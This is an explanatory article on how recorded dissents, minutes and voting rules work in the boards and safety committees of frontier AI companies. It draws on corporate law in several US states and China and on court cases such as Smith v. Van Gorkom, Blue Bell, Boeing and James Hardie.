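# Recorded dissent as a safeguard in AI company boards and safety committees

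## Boards, minutes and dissent in frontier AI companies

A recorded dissent is an opposing vote, abstention or objection entered in a meeting's official record under the member's name, with or without reasons. Company law has long included the practice. It is relevant to AI because frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, rely on small groups of directors and staff to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release.

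Suppose a four-member safety committee is reviewing a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessor did. The company's engineers have built safeguards against misuse. Three members think the safeguards are good enough and vote to clear the release. The fourth thinks the engineers tested them for too short a time and votes no. The motion carries. Recording the fourth member's name and reasons in the minutes does not change the release date. It is harder to say whether the entry changes anything else, then or later. The committee's size is realistic, since Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person panel under the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt releases at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

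### Who decides

Management, an internal safety group, a board committee and the full board can all have a part in a model's release. OpenAI sets out its process in its *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on risks of severe harm. Staff test a model and compile one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal staff body, which can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can review that decision and require reports from management, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would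 revise this framework, though two weeks later it was still applying the existing thresholds to its Astra model.

A safety body is advisory if a release can go ahead over its objection, and has blocking power if it cannot. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory because management can decide without its participation, so it cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The company's Safety and Security Committee was also advisory when it was set up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, but that September OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Anthropic's outside check is a trust that can appoint a majority of the directors, although the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker,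 2026).

The source of a blocking power affects how strong it is. A committee of directors can bind the company because the board has delegated some of its authority to the committee. An ethics board has no such authority, so it needs a contract. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), point out that even then the company can ignore the ethics board and pay for the breach, and that an ethics board inside the company can hardly make legally binding decisions. They knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

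Investors in a young technology company usually ask for board seats along with their shares, and the board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and guides decisions such as a sale of the company. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe this pattern and argue that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee would be more independent of management than a staff group, but its members would still serve alongside directors chosen by investors.

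In most of these bodies, only a majority can block a decision, so recorded dissent is a tool for outvoted members, who have no veto. If the committee's rules required a unanimous vote for release, the fourth member's "no" would block the release and nobody would need to write down the reasons.

### How minutes are made

Minutes are the official written record of a board or committee meeting. A secretary, often one of the company's lawyers, takes notes, drafts the minutes and sends them to the members for corrections. The body then approves them, usually at its next meeting. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, sends minutes to its members within a week and does not publish them, according to Schuett and colleagues.

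Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual on running meetings, minutes record what a body did and leave out what its members said. Company lawyers generally want minutes to also show which documents the directors had and that they discussed the alternatives, but they tend to advise against attributing remarks to individuals. A typical entry for the meeting above would state that the committee received two reports, put questions to management and approved the release. "Approved" could describe either a three-to-one vote or a unanimous one. To be named, the fourth member will usually have to ask and then check the draft, because the three members who won the vote also form the majority that approves the minutes.

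OpenAI's written commitments similarly concern conclusions. The company commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also commits it to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The framework contains no rule on votes or dissents. If one member worried that testing was too short, the document could list that concern as one of those conditions without naming the member or recording that they voted no because of it.

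### Forms of disagreement

A vote against is the plainest form of recorded dissent. It counts in the tally and, if the minutes give names, shows the member's position at the time of the decision. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, one member can also force a discussion by refusing consent, because a board or committee can act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing.

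A member who abstains votes neither for nor against. Schuett and colleagues list several reasons for abstaining: a member may feel poorly informed, be uncertain, or mildly disapprove without wanting to oppose the decision. A member with a conflict of interest has to abstain. Because the reasons vary, an unexplained abstention is hard to interpret afterwards. Its effect on the result depends on the voting rule. If two committee members vote for release, one votes against and one abstains, the motion passes under a rule requiring a majority of votes cast (two of three) but fails under one requiring a majority of members present (two of four). Delaware's default rule for boards requires a majority of those present, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

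Someone can object without casting a vote, either because they have no vote or because the group does not take one. The chair of the SAG makes any final decisions the group needs, so its members could disagree sharply without voting. A member can also vote yes and ask the secretary to note a reservation, for example that the reports arrived the night before.

A separate memo can carry far more argument than minutes do, in the author's own words and with the test data attached. It stays outside the official record unless the body attaches it or records receiving it. A letter may be the only form open to people without a seat. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told these bodies that communications about the firings had made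 former colleagues afraid to speak.

Resignation attracts the most attention, but the member loses both the vote and access to the company's papers. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, although chief executives who called for a slowdown in the same days added to it. Coxon was an employee and gave up no committee seat. Under securities rules, if a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must disclose the circumstances within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about them. This requirement does not apply to a director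 who votes no and stays.

### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors control property that belongs to the company, so courts treat them as fiduciaries, people who must use their power for someone else's benefit. Their duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and their duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. The ultimate beneficiaries of an ordinary company are its stockholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation, the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business have taken, must also weigh a stated public benefit. Employees on a group such as the SAG also owe the company duties, but courts developed the rule that follows with boards in mind.

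A stockholder who thinks that directors broke these duties can sue them. The court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and acted in good faith. Unless the stockholder brings facts that overcome the presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. In Delaware, a stockholder who claims that directors failed to inform themselves has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

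Two Delaware cases show how much the inquiry depends on procedure. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had agreed to sell it for $55 a share, far above the market price of about $38. The state's Supreme Court still held that they had breached their duty of care, because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation, without a valuation study. In 2006 the same court cleared Disney's directors over a severance package worth about $130 million for an executive who had served 14 months. It found that their procedure fell short of best practice, but not far enough to breach their duties.

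Courts have several reasons for not judging directors' decisions by their results. A sound decision can still fail, and a judge who went by results would condemn it whenever it did. Judges also have no particular skill at running companies. Finally, directors who were liable for every decision that failed would avoid risks that stockholders want them to take, and stockholders can protect themselves by spreading their money over many companies. This last argument fits AI safety poorly, because people harmed by a misused model did not choose the risk by buying shares and cannot diversify it away. They also generally cannot sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty.

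The rule affects which dissents are useful in court. If the fourth member writes that the release was a mistake, a judge who will not review the merits can do little with the entry. The entry is more useful if the member writes that the committee never saw results from longer tests, although it could have asked for them, because that bears on whether the directors were informed.

### Four ways a record might constrain a decision

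The fourth member's recorded dissent could constrain the company by affecting the member's own liability, serving as evidence, reaching outsiders, or changing the discussion itself. Each of these is tested below against cases from company law, bank supervision, Chinese listed companies, the Federal Reserve and the AI companies.

Under many company statutes, a director who attended a meeting is presumed to have agreed to its decisions unless their dissent or abstention is on record. Lawyers call this the presumption of assent. It gives a director who fears a lawsuit a personal reason to object openly, and colleagues who see a director protecting themselves this way may start to think about their own liability. How much this worries them depends on how likely directors are to be held personally liable.

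An objection recorded in the minutes makes it hard for the majority to claim later that nobody had seen the danger. Regulators can use their legal powers to obtain minutes, and a stockholder in a Delaware company can seek them through a books-and-records demand, a formal request to inspect company documents. But the same entry may also help the majority by indicating that they heard the opposing argument before they decided, which is close to what the business judgment rule requires of them. A company that expects outsiders to read its minutes might make decisions more carefully, or it might only take more care over how the minutes are worded.

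Outsiders can do something about a decision only if they hear of the disagreement in time. The full board could reverse a committee, trustees could replace directors, and a regulator could open an inquiry. Schuett and colleagues add pressures that need no legal power, among them publicity, open letters from employees and shareholder activism. At present the public hears only the company's collective view. In September 2026 OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, after designating it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents that judgment as what "we believe" and mentions no committee, vote or disagreement, so readers cannot tell whether everyone involved agreed.

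Recording dissent might also affect a decision before anyone votes. A member who has to sign reasons must first work out what they are, and a majority that expects to see an objection beside its decision may prefer to order the longer tests. But members may also keep back doubts that they would have voiced off the record, or settle the matter by telephone beforehand so that the meeting leaves nothing to write down. The effect may depend largely on whom the dissenter has to contradict. OpenAI's management appoints the members of the SAG for one-year terms and decides at the end of each year whether to reappoint them.

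## What a recorded dissent does for the director's own liability

Plaintiffs who sue over a board decision can name every director, including those who voted against it. Whether a dissent recorded in the minutes helps a director depends largely on where the company is incorporated, because that place's law governs its directors' duties. In many American states, a recorded dissent matters for almost any board decision. In China, it matters when a board resolution breaks the law and causes the company serious loss. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are incorporated, the statute expressly gives it effect only for unlawful dividends and share purchases.

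### States that presume agreement

Many states base their company statutes on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template maintained by a committee of the American Bar Association. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* (2005) follows it closely. A director who is present when a board or board committee acts is "deemed to have assented" unless the director objected at the outset to holding the meeting, had a dissent or abstention "entered in the minutes", or gave written notice of the dissent or abstention. The notice must reach the presiding officer before the meeting ends or go to the company immediately afterwards. A director who voted for the action cannot dissent later.

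The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Presumption of assent* (2023) also lets directors argue that the minutes wrongly left out their dissent, abstention or vote against, provided they notify the company's secretary promptly after receiving a copy.

Maryland is stricter. Under the Maryland Code (2025), a director must announce the dissent at the meeting and also do one of three things: have it entered in the minutes, file it in writing before the meeting ends, or send it within 24 hours by certified mail or electronically. The law therefore still treats a director who says nothing at the meeting and emails an objection that evening as having agreed. The Maryland text mentions only dissent, so it is unclear whether an abstention would be enough.

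The presumption settles only whether a director agreed to an action. A plaintiff still has to show that agreeing to it was a breach for which directors owe damages. Under the Model Act, this includes showing that any liability shield in the company's charter does not apply, according to a Business Law Today review of recent cases. If the directors who voted yes owe no damages, recording a dissent gives the dissenter little extra protection from liability.

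### Unlawful dividends in Delaware

Delaware has no general presumption of assent. Its closest equivalent is Section 174 of its corporation law, which covers unlawful dividends, share purchases and redemptions, usually those made without enough surplus. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability of directors for unlawful payment of dividend* (2025), directors in office at the time are jointly and severally liable for a wilful or negligent violation, so for six years each can face a claim for the full amount plus interest.

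A director who dissented or was absent "may be exonerated" by having the dissent "entered on the books containing the minutes", either at the time or immediately after learning of the payment. If a company unlawfully spends $1 billion buying back its shares, a director who voted no without getting the vote into the minutes could in principle owe the whole $1 billion. That director could seek contributions from colleagues who voted for the purchase, but would bear the risk that they could not pay.

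A charter cannot waive this liability, according to Business Law Today, but directors who relied in good faith on company records or experts are fully protected. In 2021 stockholders of Chemours, a chemical company, argued that its board had paid dividends and bought back shares while understating the company's environmental liabilities. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found no substantial likelihood that the directors were liable, in part because they had relied on the company's financial statements and consulted advisers. Directors who follow a careful procedure may therefore never need a recorded dissent, even where Delaware law gives it the most weight.

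### Unlawful resolutions in China

China's rule covers every kind of board decision. Article 125 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, applies to joint stock companies, the form that listed companies take. If a board resolution violates the law, administrative regulations, the company's articles or a shareholder resolution and causes the company serious loss, the directors who took part in adopting it must compensate the company. A director "may be exempted from liability" if there is proof that they objected and the minutes record the objection.

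Both conditions must be met, so speaking up is not enough. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun read the article as exempting a director only if the minutes record the dissent (Ma, Gon and colleagues, 2026, in *Corporate Governance 2026*). They advise the Chinese subsidiaries of multinational companies to replace single-page board resolutions with detailed minutes written at the time. Article 124 also requires directors who attend to sign the minutes. This gives a dissenter a chance to catch an omission, but it also makes the omission harder to explain for anyone who signed without reading.

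Article 125 does not expressly exempt directors who abstain. An abstainer could argue that abstaining is not "participating" in adopting a resolution, but it would be safer to vote no and check that the minutes record the vote. Compensation goes to the company, as it does under Delaware's Section 174. Outsiders harmed by an unlawful decision would have to rely on other law.

### Why Delaware directors have less to fear

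Delaware directors owe much of their protection to the backlash against the 1985 Trans Union judgment. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a set of teaching notes, describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a breach of the duty of care. Insurance rates for directors soared, and policymakers worried that qualified people would refuse to join boards. Delaware's legislature responded with Section 102(b)(7), which lets a company put a clause in its charter freeing directors from damages for carelessness. These exculpation clauses are now standard.

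JD Supra's *Officers Gain Protections Previously Afforded to Directors Only* sets out the limits on exculpation as worded since August 2022, when the legislature extended the option to officers. A charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty, for acts "not in good faith", for intentional misconduct or a "knowing violation of law", or for a director's breach of Section 174. The clause also covers only money damages, so stockholders can still ask a court to block a decision if they hear of it in time.

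Suppose a board approves a model release after tests that were plainly too short. The business judgment rule may end the case before a judge considers whether the tests were adequate. If the stockholders overcome the rule by showing gross negligence, the exculpation clause stops them from collecting damages. The directors who voted yes are then in much the same financial position as the one who voted no, so a director who thinks only of personal liability has little reason to put up with the awkwardness of dissenting.

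The clause does not protect a director who votes for a release believing it to be illegal, or one who consciously ignores a duty. In Delaware, fear of liability should therefore weigh most on directors who know something is wrong.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more interests to look after, which might seem to increase their risk of liability. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes that company's benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider interests like these only so far as doing so serves stockholders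 financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains.

Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the people affected on account of those people's interests. Their decision on how to balance the interests satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, so the usual exculpation clause covers it.

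Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue to enforce the balancing requirement, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) notes, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that would be a $10 billion stake. Once the company lists on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Listing an AI company would thus let far more investors sue, but not the public the stated benefit is meant to serve. These sections do not govern the OpenAI nonprofit, which has no stockholders.

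Delaware courts first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in a case described in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private company had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could take their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the special committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims under Section 365's safe harbor. It read the safe harbor's last condition as excluding only waste, meaning a decision so one-sided that it amounts to throwing the company's assets away. It also suggested that the usual exculpation clause would have protected the committee. A court might look harder at the release of an AI system that injured people than at a financing deal, but the safe harbor's wording does not distinguish between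 the two.

A director who writes in dissent that "we gave too little weight to public safety" is therefore accusing the majority of something for which they will rarely owe damages. An AI company could change this by writing into its charter that some failures to balance count as bad faith, because the protection in Section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". The safe harbor protects a majority that delays a release at great cost to stockholders as much as one that goes ahead, provided the directors are informed and disinterested.

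### One board or separate defendants

An individual's dissent can help in court only if the judge looks at directors individually. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the majority treated "all of the directors as one" when deciding whether the business judgment rule protected them, because they had presented a unified defense. When a judge asked during argument, their lawyer said that nothing distinguished the chief executive and the company's president from the other defendants.

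The joint defense hurt one director in particular, Thomas O'Boyle, who had been ill and missed both of the autumn meetings at which the board mishandled the sale. After the court ruled against all the directors, he hired a new lawyer and argued that he should not be liable for what the others had done in his absence. The court refused to consider the argument because it came too late. O'Boyle had already been given a special opportunity to ask for separate treatment, and he had taken part in a January meeting at which the board unanimously reaffirmed the sale. Absence or dissent is unlikely to help directors who let a joint lawyer defend them as a group.

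In *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery assessed each director's liability separately. Jeffrey Prosser controlled Emerging Communications, a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands, and bought out its other stockholders at $10.25 a share. The court put the fair value at $38.05. Six of the seven directors had voted for the deal, and Prosser had abstained. The court still held him liable because he had arranged the deal, withheld financial projections from the committee that negotiated with him, and profited from the low price. It also held liable the company's lawyer, who had worked to further Prosser's interests.

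Salvatore Muoio's position was closer to that of an uneasy committee member. He was an investment adviser who knew the telecommunications industry well. He had told the chair of the negotiating committee that it might get as much as $20 a share, but he then voted yes without objection. The judge held that he ought to have urged the board to reject the price and "should also have gone on record as voting against" it. Because he had done neither, and was seeking further business from Prosser, he could not show that his failure was merely careless. The court held Muoio, Prosser, the lawyer and two of Prosser's companies jointly liable for $27.80 a share. One investor group had acquired the right to sue over roughly two million shares, and the damages on those shares came to about $56 million.

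The other four directors paid nothing. The judge harshly criticized how some of them had done their job, but found no evidence that they knew the price was unfair. They had relied on an investment bank's opinion that it was fair, and exculpation protected them from liability for any remaining carelessness. Muoio differed from them largely in his expertise. His equivalent on an AI company's board would be a machine learning researcher who can see that a safety evaluation is weak, says so privately to the chair and then votes to release the model.

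The analogy has limits. This case involved a buyout by a controlling stockholder, so the court examined the fairness of the deal itself and required each director to show that exculpation applied. Delaware's Supreme Court made such claims harder to bring in 2015, when it required stockholders to allege facts supporting a claim against each independent director that exculpation would not cover. A product release normally involves no such conflict of interest, and its critics would first have to overcome the business judgment rule.

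### Five directors and an unlawful release

Suppose a five-member board votes three to two to release a model. The release breaks a safety law, and fines and settlements cost the company several billion dollars. Adams and Brook voted no. Adams had the dissent recorded by name in the minutes. Brook argued against the release at length, but the minutes don't mention Brook's vote or objections.

In a state with a presumption of assent, Adams has rebutted it and Brook has not. In South Dakota, Brook could have fixed this with a written notice immediately after the meeting. In Maryland, Brook would have had 24 hours to do so, because Brook had already announced the dissent aloud. In Pennsylvania, Brook could challenge the minutes promptly after receiving them. If Brook misses these chances, the law treats Brook like the three who approved the release. Even then, Brook owes nothing unless the plaintiff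 proves a breach that the company's liability shield does not cover. In 2022, Iowa's Supreme Court read the Model Act's version of that shield broadly, holding that even reckless conduct is not the "intentional infliction of harm" that would remove it.

In Delaware, Section 174 is irrelevant because the release was neither a dividend nor a share purchase, so Adams gets no statutory exemption and Brook faces no statutory presumption. Both can say that they voted against the release. Adams has the entry as proof, while Brook would have to try to prove it with colleagues' testimony, notes or emails. Both should make sure their lawyer does not present all five directors as a single group. They would also have to keep pressing the matter if they learned that the violation was continuing, since voting no once does not end a director's duty to oversee the company.

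In Delaware, the three directors who approved the release are probably protected from liability if they were careless about the law, but could be liable if they knew they were breaking it. Adams's entry could matter more to them than to Adams. If it records that Adams passed on legal advice that the release was unlawful, they will struggle to claim they did not know, but a record of only a vote against proves almost nothing about what they knew.

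The two dissenters' liability differs most in China. The three who approved the release must compensate the company if the unlawful resolution caused it serious loss. Adams may be exempt. Brook objected, which meets one of Article 125's conditions, but fails the other because the minutes left the objection out, and Brook probably signed them. Brook could argue that someone who voted no did not take part in adopting the resolution, but on the Han Kun lawyers' reading, that would not bring Brook within the exemption.

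### Whether fear of liability produces useful dissent

The argument for relying on directors' fear of liability is that dissent is uncomfortable, and directors will be more willing to object if going along with their colleagues could be ruinous. Under both Section 174 and Article 125, a director can avoid a large liability simply by having a dissent recorded. Muoio's case shows that a director who understood a bad deal can be held liable even without having arranged it.

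But these statutes do not require the dissenting director to give reasons or the majority to respond, and they do not delay the decision. In South Dakota, a director can give notice immediately after the meeting, when it is too late to influence the vote. A director who only wants to avoid a lawsuit can therefore vote no, check the minutes and make no attempt to change the decision. Maryland's requirement to announce the dissent at the meeting is better in this respect, because the other directors at least hear it.

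Fear of being sued can also push directors toward approval. At the Trans Union meeting in September 1980, a lawyer warned the directors that they might be sued if they rejected the offer. All the directors present approved it. Senior managers, who were not on the board, got the deal reopened after several of them threatened to resign. The chief executive went back to the buyer and obtained changes, but the amendments he eventually signed made it harder for the company to accept a better offer.

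A dissent made for self-protection does more good when the director has to tell colleagues something they do not know. Four directors in *Emerging Communications* escaped liability because they had no reason to doubt the bank's opinion. If Muoio had told the whole board that the price was too low, and why, those four would have had to investigate or accept a greater personal risk by voting yes. A "no" vote without explanation might have spared him the damages, but the motion would still have passed five to one and the other stockholders would have received the same $10.25 a share.

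## What courts infer from minutes: Blue Bell, Boeing and James Hardie

Exculpation clauses do not protect Delaware directors who act in bad faith, so a stockholder who wants damages usually has to find out what the directors knew and whether they ignored it. Minutes are often the best evidence available before a lawsuit begins. Judges have treated gaps in minutes as a sign that a board was not monitoring a serious danger, and have held directors to an entry they said was inaccurate.

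### The oversight claim

An oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware case, alleges that directors failed in bad faith to monitor one of the company's central risks. Chief Justice Strine (2019) described two kinds in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. In an information-systems claim, the stockholder argues that the directors set up no system at all for reporting the risk to them. In a red-flag claim, the stockholder argues that the directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it or to act on a clear warning.

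A recorded objection to a model's safety tests could help the directors defend against an information-systems claim, because it is evidence that test results were reaching them, but it could weaken their defense against a red-flag claim.

Both claims are hard to win because the directors must have known they were failing to do their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Strine gives the example of *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), in which a bank had paid $50 million in fines after employees broke rules on reporting suspicious transactions. The claim against its directors failed because the board had put a compliance program in place and received regular reports on it.

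The rulings on Blue Bell, Boeing and Walmart all came at the pleading stage, before any trial. When directors ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge takes the specific facts in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favor. Because the claim belongs to the company, the stockholder must also give reasons to doubt that the board could decide impartially whether to sue. If the judge lets the case continue, the stockholder can demand emails and question witnesses under oath, which gives the defendants a strong reason to settle. But the judge has not found that anyone did anything wrong.

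### Blue Bell

Early in 2015, a listeria outbreak in the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream manufacturers, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes through a books-and-records demand and compared them with the test results that management had received.

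| Board meeting | What management had received | What the board heard, according to the minutes and the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013, and two more lab reports from the Oklahoma plant in the previous two weeks | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests from Oklahoma, and three counts of other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
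| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, out of ten that year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Notice that Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |

The board first discussed the problem later that month, two days after the company began a limited recall.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Management had regularly reported to the board on operations, and the company had sanitation manuals, outside audits and frequent government inspections. The court thought the stockholder was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly.

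Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision. No board committee was responsible for food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and no rule required management to pass on important safety reports. The minutes supported the allegation that the bad results had never reached the directors, although some good news had. From this, the court inferred that the board had made no effort to monitor the safety of the company's main product. Strine wrote that general talk about operations did not satisfy the duty of oversight, which would otherwise be "a chimera". The manuals and inspections showed only that management was following standard rules.

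The inference could be wrong, because minutes leave out much of what people say. The directors could have discussed listeria without the secretary writing it down. This possibility did not help them at the pleading stage, because the court had to draw reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favor. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020, so the question never went to trial.

An AI company whose staff ran hundreds of safety evaluations could still have a similar gap if bad results did not reach the board. One director's recorded complaint about a missing report would not amount to a reporting system, but it would make it hard for the other directors to say later that they had not noticed the lack of one.

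The Blue Bell case also involved a dissenting vote. In February 2016 the board decided to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, both held by Paul Kruse. Kruse threatened to resign, and the board reversed its decision, with two directors voting against the reversal, including W.J. Rankin, the company's former finance chief. The Court of Chancery took Rankin's vote as evidence that he could judge impartially whether the company should sue Kruse. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Rankin owed his career to Kruse's family and voting against someone is much easier than suing them. A recorded dissent is therefore weak evidence that a director is independent in general.

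### Boeing in 2021 and Walmart in 2023

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. When stockholders demanded books and records, Boeing produced more than 44,000 documents totaling over 630,000 pages. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the stockholders' oversight claim against the directors go ahead. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss it. Because Boeing had produced so many documents, Zurn found it reasonable to infer that exculpatory facts missing from them did not exist.

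The volume of documents makes this inference stronger than the one in Blue Bell. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to produce papers that help its directors, and a board that was seriously engaged with safety would probably have left some trace in 630,000 pages. The inference is still not proof, because the directors may have discussed safety without documenting it. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, Boeing's directors stressed that the judge had ruled on a "partial record" at an early stage. The case settled before trial for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and governance reforms, as Zurn (2026) recounted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

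A court had drawn this kind of inference before the Boeing case. *Best Practices for Minute-Taking*, a guide by the law firm Sidley, describes *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which a company had promised to repair its financial controls and three years later announced that it had to restate its accounts. The minutes of its board and audit committee gave no sign that the directors had attended to many of the issues in dispute. The judge concluded that the most reasonable explanation was that they had not.

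Redacting minutes can have the same effect as omitting details from them. Walmart stockholders sued over the company's role in the American opioid crisis, alleging among other things that it had failed to comply with a settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Walmart produced minutes of its compliance executives' meetings, but redacted them so heavily that readers could see only the topics. The judge reasoned that a discussion about the status of compliance projects might have been about good or poor progress. At the pleading stage, the stockholders were entitled to the assumption that it was poor, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, in *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors*.

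The April 2023 ruling decided only that the stockholders had sued in time, and the redacted minutes came from executives, not the board. But its reasoning could extend to unredacted minutes, because an entry stating that a committee "discussed the model's safeguards" gives a judge no more information than Walmart's topic headings did.

The Walmart judge also discussed which risks are central enough to support an oversight claim. A risk may qualify if the company's mission statement or policies make it a priority, or if the company boasts publicly about handling it well. AI companies that advertise their safety work would therefore struggle to argue that safety was a side issue for their boards.

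### Boeing again in 2026

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet, injuring eight people. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Stockholders sued the directors again, and the case went to the same judge, Zurn, who had since joined the Supreme Court. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, lawyers from the firm that defended the directors, reported that Zurn dismissed the case "in full and with prejudice" in August 2026.

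This time the documents showed that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. A new Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and received regular reports on defects, suppliers and employees' complaints. The stockholders quoted these reports over 95 pages of their complaint and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn replied that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

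Zurn explained that a report counts as a red flag only if it warns the board that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster. The problem must also resemble the one that later caused the harm, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. One report stated that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not treat it as a red flag, because it also described management's response, including new training and research into the causes.

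Most objections by a safety committee member would probably not meet this standard. "I am not comfortable with these safeguards" describes a general risk. An objection that the company has skipped a test required by law comes much closer to meeting it. Zurn distinguished legal risks from business risks. Directors have no discretion to break the law, but courts largely leave business risks to them. If no law sets a minimum length for safety tests, a judge may well treat a decision to test for only ten days as a business risk.

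The two Boeing cases suggest that records of board attention protect directors, but they are weaker evidence that such records protect the public, because a board can hear about a problem and approve a plan at every meeting without solving it. Federal investigators linked the missing bolts to "systemic nonconformance issues" in production, even though the board had by then been receiving safety reports for years.

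### James Hardie

Directors of the Australian company James Hardie said an entry in their board's minutes was wrong. The company made building materials and had once used asbestos in them. On February 15, 2001, its board met to separate the company from two subsidiaries that faced asbestos claims by placing them under a new compensation foundation. The company then told the stock exchange that the foundation had enough money to pay the claims, but it was more than A$1 billion short, according to Bright Law's *ASIC v Hellicar*.

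The minutes recorded that the directors had received a draft of this announcement at the meeting and approved it. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, took seven non-executive directors to court for approving it. The directors denied approving it. Mondaq's *High Court gives James Hardie directors the shove* reports that no one at the meeting could remember what had happened. The minutes were wrong in several other respects, and lawyers had drafted them before the meeting.

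The trial judge found that the directors had approved the announcement. The New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned that finding, partly because ASIC had not called as a witness a solicitor who had been at the meeting. The High Court of Australia unanimously restored the finding in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Meredith Hellicar & Ors* (2012).

The judges relied heavily on the fact that the board had approved the February minutes at its April meeting and the chairman had signed them as correct. The February and April minutes were both business records and "evidence of the truth of the matters" in them, according to a passage quoted in *What the Hardie ruling means*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). The February minutes kept their value as evidence despite their errors, because the board had formally adopted them soon after the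 meeting. The High Court saw nothing unfair in ASIC's decision not to call the solicitor as a witness and no reason to assume that his evidence would have hurt ASIC's case, as CLMR's *Decision in ASIC's Appeals in James Hardie Matter* (2012) explains.

The trial judge had fined each of the seven directors A$30,000 and banned them from managing companies for five years. After the High Court sent the case back, the appeal court reduced the fines to A$20,000 or A$25,000 and the bans to roughly two years. The fines were tiny compared with the shortfall, but a ban is a serious penalty for professional directors.

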